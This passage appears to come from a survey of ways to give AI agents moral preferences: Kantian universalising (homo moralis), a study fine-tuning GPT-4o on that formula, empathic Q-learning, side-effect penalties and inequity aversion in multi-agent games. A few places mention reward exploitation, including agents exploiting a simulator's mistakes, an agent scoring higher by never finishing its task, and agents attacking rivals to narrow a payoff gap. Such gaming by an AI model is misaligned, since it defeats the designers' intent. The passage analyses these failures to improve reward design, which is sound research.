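| Cooperate | 26.5 | 65 |
| Defect | 44.5 | 25 |

If the agent cooperates, it loses 18 points against the opponent it expects and gains 40 in the imagined case. It therefore cooperates when 40κ exceeds 18(1 − κ), which is when κ is above about 0.31.

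If the agent can randomise, it starts to cooperate some of the time at κ ≈ 0.26 and always cooperates from 0.375. Two players who each cooperate half the time sometimes get 90 and 10, an average of 50 per player. This is slightly more than 45, the average of 65 and 25, so the imagined payoff rises fastest when the agent first starts to cooperate.

The same formula describes a selfish agent who believes that, with probability κ, the other party is an exact copy of him. A designer can use this in training by having each policy play a copy of itself in a share κ of its games and other agents in the rest. The policy's average score is then $u_\kappa$, so she doesn't need a separate moral term. But the copy must change whenever the policy changes. If the learner treats its opponent as fixed while it looks for improvements, as in ordinary self-play, it will learn to defect.

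### The evolutionary argument

Alger and Weibull proposed the formula in a study of how preferences evolve, not as a design for machines. They asked which preferences would survive in a population where people meet in pairs, can't see each other's preferences, and spread their own according to the payoffs they earn. The answer depends on the index of assortativity, σ, which is the chance that a rare newcomer with different preferences meets another of its own kind. σ is zero if everyone meets at random, and one half between siblings who inherit their values from one parent or the other.

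They show that *homo moralis* is stable when κ equals σ. A newcomer who plays $y$ among residents who play $x$ earns $(1-\sigma)\,\pi(y, x) + \sigma\,\pi(y, y)$ on average. Residents with κ = σ already choose their strategy to maximise this quantity, so a newcomer can at best match them. The theorem assumes that the residents have a single best reply to their own strategy, and it covers only newcomers whose type would behave differently. They also show that newcomers can displace any type with a single settled strategy that differs from the one *homo moralis* would use, provided that every kind of newcomer can arise.

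Selfishness therefore does badly when σ is positive, unless selfish and moral people act the same way. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, *homo moralis* defects until κ reaches 1/4, so selfishness does not do badly there while σ is below 1/4. To illustrate where σ might come from, Alger and Weibull imagine business students in classes of a hundred. If a new course changes the ethics of forty students in one class, and graduates find half their business partners among classmates, σ is about 0.2.

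*Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) gives a counterexample to the theorem and a way to repair it. The theorem also fails if the players may settle into mixed equilibria or coordinate on asymmetric ones. According to the paper, with mixed equilibria, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism with a weight of σ on the other person's payoff.

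A designer can give an agent any κ she likes, so she doesn't need to wait for this dispute to end. A settled theorem would show which preferences spread under given patterns of meeting, but not which κ she should choose, because a preference can spread without being correct, a point made in the debunking arguments about evolved values.

### How universalising differs from altruism

A universaliser and an altruist behave almost identically in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above and the same 0.3 chance of cooperation, an altruist cooperates once the weight he gives the other player's payoff exceeds 0.29, while the universaliser's threshold is 0.31. The two differ much more when the result depends on several people.

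Suppose ten people can fund a project only if all of them pay 2, in which case each gains 10. The agent is one of the ten and expects nobody else to pay. If it pays, it loses 2 and the project still fails, but if everyone paid, each would be 8 better off. A universaliser that gives weight κ to the outcome if everyone did the same scores paying at −2(1 − κ) + 8κ and not paying at zero, so it pays once κ exceeds 0.2. An altruist with the same expectation doesn't pay, however much it cares about the other nine, because its payment wouldn't help them.

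Now suppose the project needs only one payer and someone else is going to pay. Our agent gets 10 if it keeps its money and 8 if it pays too. But if everyone kept their money, nobody would get anything, so keeping it scores only 10(1 − κ). The universaliser again pays once κ exceeds 0.2, which wastes 2 points. The altruist keeps its money because the project is already funded.

A higher price reverses the roles of the altruist and the universaliser. If paying costs 12, one payer is enough and nobody else will pay, the payer loses 2 overall while the other nine gain 10 each. An altruist pays if he weights their gains at just over 0.02 or more. A universaliser who cannot randomise refuses at every κ, because if all ten paid 12 to gain 10, everyone would be worse off.

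Universalisers do better if they are allowed to randomise. With κ = 0.5, the agent would pay about 30% of the time in the second case and about 20% in the third. If ten people each pay with those probabilities, they will usually fund the project without all of them paying. Randomising doesn't help in the first case, where the project needs all ten people to pay.

These examples suggest a way to tell the two kinds of agent apart by their choices. In the first case, if each person's gain from a successful project rises from 10 to 30 while nobody else is willing to pay, the altruist's choice can't change, because the outcomes he can bring about are the same. The universaliser's threshold falls from 0.2 to about 0.07, so an agent with κ = 0.1 starts to pay. The same test distinguishes universalising from envy, dislike of inequality and any other preference that depends only on the payoffs people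 actually receive. Alger and Weibull show formally that, in general, no rescaling of an altruist's utility turns it into that of *homo moralis*.

Universalising can even leave other people worse off than selfishness would. In an example that Alger and Weibull credit to Ariel Rubinstein, two players get nothing if they choose the same option. If they choose differently, the one who picks the first option gets 2 and the other gets 1. A fully Kantian traveller visits a country where everybody always picks the first option. He picks each option half the time, because that would be the best rule if everyone followed it, so his hosts get 1 on average. A selfish traveller would always pick the second option, and his hosts would get 2.

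### Teaching the formula to a language model

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model. They trained one to be purely self-interested and the other to follow the *homo moralis* formula with κ = 0.5.

Each version learned from 400 synthetic examples of a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees what the first has done, with whole-number payoffs of up to 100. The model had to say what it would do as first player, as second player after cooperation, and as second player after defection. A program calculated the best answer, assuming that other players cooperate at the rates people did in an earlier experiment (33%, 28% and 11% for the three decisions). The model then learned to reproduce a written calculation that ended in this answer. In 320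 of the examples, the best answer differed from what an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality would have chosen.

Lu and colleagues tested the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, with six payoff variants of each game and 50 runs of each variant. In the trust game, the first player may invest money with the second, who then shares the proceeds or keeps them. In the ultimatum game, the first player offers an equal or an unequal split, and the second accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the offer, both get 10 points. The human figures below come from 112 people in an experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger.

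| Decision | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperate after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invest | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Share the proceeds | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offer an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
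| Accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

GPT-4o already cooperated almost every time, so moral training could hardly make it more cooperative, but it did make the model's cooperation depend more on the payoffs. In the clearest case, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, the morally trained model cooperated only 32% of the time after cooperation and 38% after defection.

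The formula explains these seemingly erratic results. Two cooperators get 45 each in this game, while a pair that ends up with 90 and 10 averages 50. Since the agent is equally likely to play either role, a rule that lets one player exploit the other has the higher universal payoff. At κ = 0.5, the best strategy is to defect when playing first and cooperate after a defection, and it is almost tied with cooperating first and defecting second. A moral version without identity cues chose the first of these strategies every time. The formula does not penalise inequality as long as either player could have received the larger payoff, so this choice applies it correctly, though few people would call the result moral.

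In the other two games, the moral version often departs from the formula. In the ultimatum game, the two players' shares add up to 100 in every split, equal or unequal, so universalising gives no reason to prefer one split to another. It gives no reason to reject an offer either, because rejection leaves both players with 10. Lu and colleagues describe a Kantian player as one who offers the unequal split and accepts anything. Their moral version always offered the equal split, which made sense given how often it expected others to reject. But it also rejected half of all unequal offers, and it chose 10 points over 15 in 98% of runs.

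The trust game shows the same thing. In two of the six variants, both players get 50 if the second player shares. If the second player keeps everything, they get 80 and 20 or 90 and 10, depending on the variant. The average is 50 either way, so self-interest should break the tie and the agent should keep the money. The moral version shared 30% of the time in one variant and every time in the other. It seems to have learned something closer to fairness and reciprocity than to the rule that produced its training data.

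Lu and colleagues also fitted a utility function to the choices in all three games. Besides κ, the function includes a penalty for each point the agent is ahead of the other player and another for each point it is behind.

| | Fitted κ | κ in training | Fitted penalty for being ahead | Penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | – | 0.24 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | – | 0.61 | – |
| Self-interested version | 0.17 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
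| Moral version | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0 |

The rise in κ from 0.05 to 0.41 is the best evidence that the moral training worked. But the penalty for being ahead should have dropped to zero, and at 0.44 it is still nearly twice the human figure. The self-interested version is a useful control, because its κ more than tripled even though its training data contained no universalising. Lu and colleagues suggest that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to behave as it does, because the two halves of the formula give almost the same number. They also mention the small training set. Either explanation is a reason to treat the 0.41 with caution.

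### Whether a prompt would have been enough

Prompting is easier than training, so Lu and colleagues also tested prompts on GPT-4o without further training. Given a self-interested prompt to earn as many points as possible for itself, the model still cooperated 100% of the time after the other player had cooperated, although defecting always earns more points at that stage. Given a moral prompt to consider whether its action would lead to good outcomes if the other participant acted the same way, it cooperated 99% of the time, both when moving first and when following a cooperator. This rate hardly changed with the payoffs, so the model missed the case where the formula recommends something other than cooperating.

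The comparison favours training because the prompts were a few sentences long and contained no formula, while each training example worked through one. A prompt with the formula and a solved example might have closed much of the gap. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that detailed prompts could enforce the desired choices, but they regard this as imposing the decision from outside rather than giving the model a preference.

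The choice of model also matters. Two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o3-mini and o4-mini, cooperated in at most 2% of prisoner's dilemma decisions on average, even though they had not been trained to be self-interested. Moral training would have had far more room to change their behaviour than GPT-4o's, but this experiment does not show whether it would have succeeded.

### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues then tested the trained models on problems very different from those used in training. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, they asked each model to imagine riding with a coworker or a relative in a car that could either kill 20 pedestrians or swerve and kill its passengers. The model then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to buy a car that always saves the most lives. The self-interested model's rating was 87.5 with a coworker and 20 with a relative, while the moral model's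 ratings were 67 and 66.

Lu and colleagues interpret the moral version's steady ratings as a sign of a rule that treats everyone alike. But GPT-4o without this training was nearly as steady, with ratings of 71 and 66. The self-interested version's ratings are harder to explain. A selfish buyer should want the car that protects its passengers, because the buyer would die in the swerving car whoever sat next to them. Yet the model rated the protective car at 1 with a coworker and 0 with a relative.

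The pricing test is more revealing because the formula gives a numerical prediction. Two copies of a model sold competing products over 300 rounds, and Lu and colleagues averaged the prices in the last 20 rounds of three runs. Sellers who each maximise their own profit in a single round would charge 1.47, while a monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.93. One prompt stressed protecting profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival usually increases sales.

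| Sellers | Price, profit prompt | Price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o models | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two self-interested versions | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral versions | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral sellers charged least, which is good for customers, and Lu and colleagues consider their below-competitive price consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that could be universal. But the formula implies a higher price. The monopoly price is the one that would earn a seller the most if its competitor charged the same. Solving the model's demand equations for two sellers with κ = 0.5 gives a price of about 1.71 in a single round, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. A universalising seller should also collude more readily than a selfish one, because fixing prices is a form of cooperation. The utility function behind the moral versions' training data therefore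 does not explain why they charged 1.44.

Each condition had only three runs, so the differences may also be partly due to chance. When a moral and a self-interested version competed under the profit prompt, both charged more than two moral versions did (1.68 and 1.66). The moral seller tended to settle on a price and keep it, which allowed the self-interested seller to keep its price high and earn more.

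The strangest result is that fine-tuning GPT-4o on prisoner's dilemmas raised its score on an ordinary safety test. Its score on StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to prompts designed to extract harmful answers, rose from 0.22 to 0.84. Lu and colleagues give a single score for "the fine-tuned model", so the gain may have nothing to do with universalising. Practice in step-by-step reasoning alone could explain it.

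### Simulating everyone, or testing the rule in logic

In a two-player game, a program can look up the universal payoff as a single number in the payoff table. Most acts have no payoff table, so an agent has to work out what would happen if everyone did the same. Kwon and colleagues did this in 2023 by simulating everyone taking the action.

Suppose twenty people are queuing at a counter, and one of them walks to the front to ask for a napkin, which takes five seconds. If six of the twenty want only a napkin and all six do this, the others wait half a minute longer. If everyone who wants a meal walks to the front, there is no queue left. Both acts break the same rule and cause only a small delay when done once, but the simulation shows how their effects differ when everyone does the same. The result depends on how many people would want to do the same thing, so the agent needs a good estimate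 of that number as well as a model of the counter.

As with the earlier methods, the designer can mix the simulated outcome into the reward with weight κ, apply a penalty when the simulated world is worse than the present one, or block the act. Accurate simulation is difficult because the agent has to predict a world in which everybody behaves in some unusual way, and its experience may contain nothing like it. An agent will also tend to exploit the simulator's mistakes, as it does a classifier's.

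A second approach, which researchers have pursued as recently as 2026, tests a maxim in formal logic. The program represents the maxim as a circumstance, an act and a purpose. It then assumes that everyone in that circumstance performs the act, and searches for a contradiction with the purpose. For the lying promise, the program might derive that if everyone who needs money makes a false promise, nobody believes such promises, so nobody lends on them and the promise can't obtain the money. This contradicts the purpose, so the program rejects the maxim.

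The second and third steps of that derivation are facts about people, so someone has to supply them as axioms. If the axioms omit how lenders react to dishonesty, the lying promise passes the test. Logic makes the argument easy to inspect, but the conclusion still depends on whether the psychological assumptions are accurate and complete.

A logical test of this kind also works as a filter, so it can reject maxims but can't rank the ones that pass. Of our three plans, it might reject only A, and the agent would then choose B. The Kantian duty to help others some of the time is especially hard to enforce by filtering single acts, because no single refusal to help violates it. The program would have to keep a record of the agent's past choices and reject the maxim of never helping. A weight on the universal payoff, by contrast, can rank C above B, as long as the principal might himself have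 needed the help.

### Universalising in a written constitution

Some developers train language models on principles written in ordinary language. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It does not prescribe a single moral theory, but it mentions ideals related to universalisation as helpful in moral judgement. Its examples are the golden rule, veils of ignorance, and asking which policies one would want a broader class of agents to follow in a similar situation.

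The constitution also applies a kind of universalising to everyday requests. The model usually can't check who is asking, so it should imagine the whole range of people who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. This imagined case is close to the real one, because thousands of people may send similar messages and copies of one model will answer most of them in much the same way. The payoff "if everyone used my strategy" is therefore a fair estimate of the strategy's actual results, and even an agent with no interest in morality would have reason to calculate it.

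Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude helps produce training data from it, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. The model therefore learns universalising as one consideration among many, from examples that reflect the whole document. Developers do not set a κ, so they could not simply raise a number if they thought the model universalised too little. But the model can judge when it is worth asking what would happen if everyone did the same, which would help it avoid paying for a project that someone else has already funded.

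### Who has to be doing the same thing

Each of these methods requires a definition of "doing the same". The definition seems obvious in a symmetric game, where both players have the same options, but not when people have different roles. For example, a judge can't ask what would happen if the defendant also passed sentence.

Alger and Weibull treat the roles as if a fair lottery assigned them. A strategy then specifies what to do in each role, and the universal payoff is the average over both roles. They apply this to a rich person who can give money to a poor one, where either might have been the rich one. Suppose the rich person has 100, the poor person has 20, and each person's well-being is the logarithm of their wealth. With κ = 1, the rich person gives 40, so both end up with 60. The gift falls to 20 when κ = 0.5 and to nothing when κ is 0.2 or below.

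An altruist with the same weight would give the same amounts, because the poor person has nothing to decide. The same holds for our three plans. If the principal is as likely to be in the neighbours' position as in his own, universalising with weight κ means maximising $u + \kappa v$. κ then acts as a welfare weight, with the same thresholds as before.

This match depends on the lottery being fair. If $q$ is the chance that the principal is the one who acts, the effective weight on the neighbours is

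$$\frac{\kappa\,(1 - q)}{q}$$

At $q = 0.5$ this is κ. At $q = 0.9$ it is κ/9, so even a fully Kantian agent picks plan A. At $q = 1$, when the principal owns the factory upstream and will never live below it, the neighbours don't count at all. A designer who wants the agent to protect them has to set $q = 0.5$ even though she knows it is false. Doing so is a moral decision, much the same one Hare made when he asked people to imagine themselves in every position.

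The lottery can also stop an agent from writing exceptions for itself. In the first prisoner's dilemma of this section, suppose an agent called number 17 adopts the strategy "defect if you are number 17, otherwise cooperate". If everyone follows it, number 17 gets 90, so the strategy passes the universalising test. Hare's ban on naming individuals excludes this strategy, but not one that describes number 17 precisely enough to fit nobody else. If the agent must evaluate the strategy without knowing which player it will be, the strategy is worth 50, the average of 90 and 10, which is less than the 65 from mutual cooperation. With the payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, however, the agent would still prefer the exception, because mutual cooperation is worth only 45.

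Some exceptions are worth having, but an agent that may not refer to differences between people can't make them. When one payer is enough to fund the project, the rule "the oldest of us pays" is worth 9.8 to someone equally likely to be any of the ten, compared with 8 if everybody pays. Alger and Weibull similarly suggest that in the country with the unhelpful traveller, a public draw could decide who takes which option. Two Kantians would then average 1.5 instead of 0.75.

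The economist John Roemer proposes a different way to handle unequal positions. In his account, people ask whether they would want everyone to change what they do by the same factor, rather than what would happen if everyone did the same thing. Someone who contributes 20 to a common fund and wants to contribute 10 must ask whether she would also want a poorer neighbour to go from 4 to 2. This lets people contribute different amounts without imagining swapping places. It works for quantities such as money or hours, but not for choices with no natural scale, such as whether to tell a lie.

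In the sellers' case, the recommended price depends on who counts as "everyone". If only the two firms count, universalising leads to a price near the monopoly level. The recommended price is lower if the lottery also includes the customers, who lose when prices rise. In Lu and colleagues' training examples, the only roles were first and second player, each with a probability of one half, and nothing in the formula or the 400 examples indicated whether a customer counts as a player.

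## Adding other people's welfare to the agent's reward

Instead of settling whether customers count as players, a designer can add their welfare directly to the agent's reward. With one affected party this gives $u + wv$, the score used for the three plans. With several, each can have a weight of its own:

$$u + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

To use this formula, the designer has to decide whom to include in the sum, find a number for each $v_i$ and set the weights. She may also replace the plain sum with a term that compares people's payoffs.

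### Who counts

Anyone the designer leaves out has a weight of zero, and she can leave people out without noticing. One algorithm described below considers only the agent nearest to the learner, so it doesn't protect anyone further away. By contrast, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, want an agent to consider even "reactive processes" such as the climate and waterways. A river has no payoffs, so the designer has to base its value on the people and animals that depend on it, or on somebody's view of how a river ought to be.

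The size of the group also matters. With a weight of 0.1 on each of 1,000 strangers, an agent values a gain of 0.1 units for every stranger as much as its principal's entire payoff of 10. Dividing the sum by the number of strangers prevents this, but then serious harm to one person has little effect on the agent's choice. If one of the 1,000 strangers loses six units under plan A, the average falls by only 0.006, and the agent picks A even with a weight of 1 on that average.

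### Valuing another's situation as one's own

The golden rule suggests a cheap way to estimate $v$, which is to ask what the agent would want in the other's place. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, turned this into an algorithm. The agent learns an ordinary Q-value for each action. The program also builds an imaginary state in which the agent and its nearest neighbour have swapped places, and uses $Q$ to value that state. A second estimate, $Q_{\text{emp}}$, combines the two. After an action that earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$, training moves the estimates towards these targets:

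$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

$$y_{\text{emp}} = b\,y + (1-b)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_{\text{swap}}, a')$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest $Q_{\text{emp}}$. The number $b$ is its selfishness. At $b = 1$ it is an ordinary learner, and at $b = 0.5$ it weights both parties equally. The welfare weight is $(1-b)/b$, so a selfishness of 0.25 gives the other party three times the agent's own weight. Both targets use the selfish estimate $Q$, so the agent evaluates each action as if it would act selfishly from the next step on.

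In the first test, a robot shared a grid with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned a point for every step it survived, up to 500. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. A harmed cat left the grid, which removed the only danger to the robot, so selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it. They had learned that collisions were bad for themselves, and nobody had to tell them that harming cats was bad. An ordinary learner with a hand-written penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also learned to avoid it, so projection's advantage is that the designer doesn't have to list the harm.

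In the second test, a robot and a person collected nine batteries. Each collector's first battery was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot that takes all nine earns 5.4, while a five-four split is worth 7.4 in total. The rewards were most equal at $b = 0.5$. At $b = 0.25$, the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the person.

Both tests suit the method, because what harms the robot also harms the cat and the person. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall, which does nothing for a cat. Overlooking a harm is more dangerous than counting a benefit that isn't there. Suppose plan A harms the neighbours by making noise at night, but the agent doesn't mind noise. It estimates their loss at zero and picks A at $w = 0.5$, although it would pick C if it knew the true figures.

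*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) updates the idea by having each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it sees happen to others, so the program no longer has to construct swapped states. In one test, five agents earned points by eating apples, which grew only if somebody cleaned a river. Two of the agents valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1. Agents that projected their own values onto others achieved about the same total as agents that could read each other's true rewards, and shared it more evenly. But no version gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. The test also covered only a mild difference in values, since apples were good for every agent. Mohamed and colleagues concede that a model of one's own reward can't cover agents whose rewards come from different events.

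### What others will still be able to do

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't assume that others resemble the agent. They give it a set of value functions, each of which states how much reward somebody can expect from any state of the world, and a probability for each function. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, its last reward becomes

$$\alpha_1 r + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

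Before that, it receives only $\alpha_1 r$. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the "caring coefficient" $\alpha_2$ is a welfare weight on what others will be able to achieve afterwards. The functions can describe people whose abilities and aims are very different from the agent's.

The main experiments used a small grid world where agents make boxes. To make a box, an agent needs wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. In one version, two agents worked at the same time. One followed a fixed routine, and the other received a share of that agent's reward as it was earned.

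| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

A selfish agent leaves with the key in its hand. Returning the key loses the agent 1 point and saves the other agent 90, so the agent will return it if the weight on the other's reward is just above 1/90. If the weight is above 1, the agent also lets the other use the key first, which loses the agent eight points, gains the other eight, and leaves the total unchanged. When the two worked one after the other, a high weight reduced the total. The first agent lost 12 points carrying extra wood to the factory, although the second could have fetched it while losing the same number of points or fewer.

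Putting a high weight on one person's welfare can also hurt a third person. In another example, agent 2 has a garden on the shortest route to an exit and loses 20 points if someone walks through it. With a weight of 1 on agent 2, the acting agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it counts agent 2's losses ten times, so it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the longer route. If the fence prevents one crossing, agent 2 avoids losing 20 points, but the acting agent and agent 3 together lose more than 50, so the group is worse off overall.

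This method fails when the value functions are wrong, and the experiments don't show how to get correct ones. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing but leave the problem open. Under their reward, an agent can also score higher by never finishing its task. Suppose it loses a point per step, the discount factor is 0.9, and others can expect −20 once it has finished. Finishing in one step scores −1 − 18 = −19, while carrying on forever scores −10. They prove that this second problem disappears when there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is sure to finish.

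### Learning from what others do

The agent can also infer other people's rewards from their behaviour, as it does its principal's. Bussmann and colleagues mention this as a way to follow the "platinum rule" of treating others as they would want to be treated. For example, a learner that sees a cat ignore every socket could work out that sockets have no value to cats.

But preferences can be inferred from behaviour only when the behaviour reflects choices, and the cat in the experiment moved at random. A learner that treated the cat's movements as evidence would conclude that it didn't mind being run over, while the projecting robot left it alone. Behaviour also reveals little about how much people dislike a harm they can't avoid, such as noise the neighbours can't escape.

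The agent can therefore combine the two methods, starting from projection when it meets someone new and correcting the estimate as it watches them. Bussmann et al. and Mohamed et al. both suggest this combination, but neither group has tested it. Bussmann et al. also propose letting others signal when something has hurt them badly, which would help people whose behaviour reveals little.

### Preserving options that nobody wants

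Some designers try to avoid estimating anybody's welfare. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for keeping its own options open. A future task is to bring the world into some particular state, and every possible state is equally likely to be the goal. If the agent needs $N_i(s)$ steps to reach goal $i$ from state $s$, then in a predictable world it receives an extra reward proportional to

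$$\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{N_i(s)}$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of that task. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer do any task that involves the vase, so it loses reward. In four grid worlds with a vase or movable boxes, an ordinary learner caused between one and three side effects per episode. The exact version of the method caused none in the three worlds small enough to run it, and an approximation averaged about one in the largest, where the ordinary learner caused three.

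In a fifth world, a sushi dish moved along a belt towards a diner. The agent took the dish off the belt because no task involving the sushi would be possible once someone had eaten it. Krakovna and colleagues corrected this by comparing the agent's options with those it would have had if it had done nothing. With this baseline, the exact agent left the sushi alone.

The baseline doesn't help with objects that would have lasted. Because the reward treats all states as equally likely goals, the agent has as much reason to preserve a heap of rubbish as the vase, even if everyone would like the rubbish gone. The agent also doesn't protect options that only other people lose. If it walks off with the factory key, it keeps its own options, so this reward may give it no reason to put the key back. The baseline also removes any reason to help, since no outcome scores higher than keeping the options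 inaction would have left, and an agent that stood still while the diner choked would lose nothing.

*Be Considerate* includes a comparable rule for other people's prospects. It replaces $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the initial state. This cap means the agent is penalised for leaving people worse off than they were at the start but isn't rewarded for making them better off. In one example, several agents want to play with a doll. An agent without the cap moves the doll closer to most of them, while an agent with the cap leaves it where it is, because moving it would make one of them worse off.

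### Sums, gaps and ratios

A plain weighted sum ignores who is ahead. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility in 1999 that depends on it:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The α term penalises the agent for getting less reward than others, and the β term penalises it for getting more. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes these terms as simple models of envy and guilt.

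With two parties, the formula reduces to welfare weights. While the principal is ahead, his utility is $u - \beta(u - v)$, which ranks plans as a welfare weight of $\beta/(1-\beta)$ would. The agent therefore switches from A to B at β = 1/4 and from B to C at β = 2/7. When the neighbours are ahead, his utility is $u - \alpha(v - u)$, which gives a negative weight of $-\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. Guilt therefore acts as concern for the neighbours' welfare until they draw level, after which envy acts as spite. Unlike an agent with a high welfare weight, an inequity-averse agent never prefers plan D, at (5, 7), to C if β is below 1.

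Social value orientation, or SVO, comes from psychology and sets a target ratio. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the ratio as an angle, where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the others' average reward and $k$ is the strength of the term:

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}, \qquad U_i = r_i - k\,\lvert\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta\rvert$$

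A target of 0° is individualistic, 45° aims at equal shares, and 90° aims at giving everything to others. The angle doesn't depend on how much there is to share. Plan C, at (6, 5), misses a 45° target by about 5 degrees, while a plan that gives everybody 1 point meets it exactly. If each degree subtracts a full point, the agent prefers 1 point each. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) points out a different error, caused by negative payoffs. Plan A, at (10, −6), has the same angle as (−10, 6), so the term can't distinguish exploiting the neighbours from making a large sacrifice for them.

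(Some later work uses the name SVO for a plain weighted sum in which the angle sets the weights.)

### What happened when groups of agents used these terms

Most experiments with these terms train a group of agents together, giving each agent its own reward plus the social term. Hughes and colleagues used two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted water source, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who pick too many ruin the orchard. Players can also fine each other, which takes 1 point from the player who fines and 50 from the target. Because rewards arrive at different times, each agent compared running totals that give older rewards less weight.

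Guilt worked in Cleanup, where two agents in groups of five guilty agents regularly cleaned and the total reward was high. But guilty agents were easy to exploit, so nearly the whole group had to feel guilt. Envy worked in Harvest, where even one envious agent among five kept the orchard from being depleted by fining greedy agents, although the fines used up much of what the group gained. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the social term, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that it helped mainly by giving early warning of damage that would otherwise become visible much later. The Harvest result also shows that a cooperative outcome reveals little about motives, since the term that produced it gives negative weight to the reward of anyone who is ahead.

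McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on versions of the same games, with five agents playing at a time. An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same reward.

| Target angles in the population | Harvest total | Harvest equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
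| Mixed, around 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The pure altruists earned a lot as a group, but a few of them received most of it. Each was rewarded for the apples others ate, but some agents still had to eat them, and a small number specialised in doing so. Mixed populations avoided this inequality. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, that an agent trained to respond to such mixed groups copes better with new partners in some situations.

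In all these games the players had the same abilities and valued apples equally, but Demir and colleagues gave half the players in Harvest 0.5 points per apple and the other half 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners were penalised so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving. Under SVO, the low earners attacked the high earners with a beam that removes a player for 25 steps, because this narrowed the gap. Demir and colleagues fixed both terms by rescaling each agent's running total to the range between its lowest and highest values so far, and the attacks stopped.

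The repair is questionable as an account of fairness. If one person's welfare has ranged from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, it treats them as equally well off when each is at their best. That makes sense if the ranges differ only because they use different units, but not if the first person is poor.

Mohamed and colleagues compared the terms directly in 2026, again with five agents in Cleanup. When agents added the average of the others' true rewards to their own, the group collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got nothing and two agents did 96% of the cleaning. With inequity aversion and projected rewards, the total was about 12% lower, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

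Inequity aversion did worse with true rewards than with projected ones. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. The projecting agents also estimated what each player could expect next, while the agents with true rewards did not, so the comparison doesn't show that projected rewards are better than true ones. When agents could see only part of the map, estimating future rewards caused cooperation to collapse, because they reacted to inequalities that didn't exist.

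### Outsiders and language models

A language model's answers often affect people who neither ask for them nor compare them, such as a neighbour who would suffer from a plan that the model helps to write. The harm judgements in Safe RLHF partly make up for this, because annotators can mark an answer as harmful to someone who will never read it, but the method gives no reward for helping that person. Animals can't compare answers, so their welfare affects a reward model only through human raters' views about that welfare.

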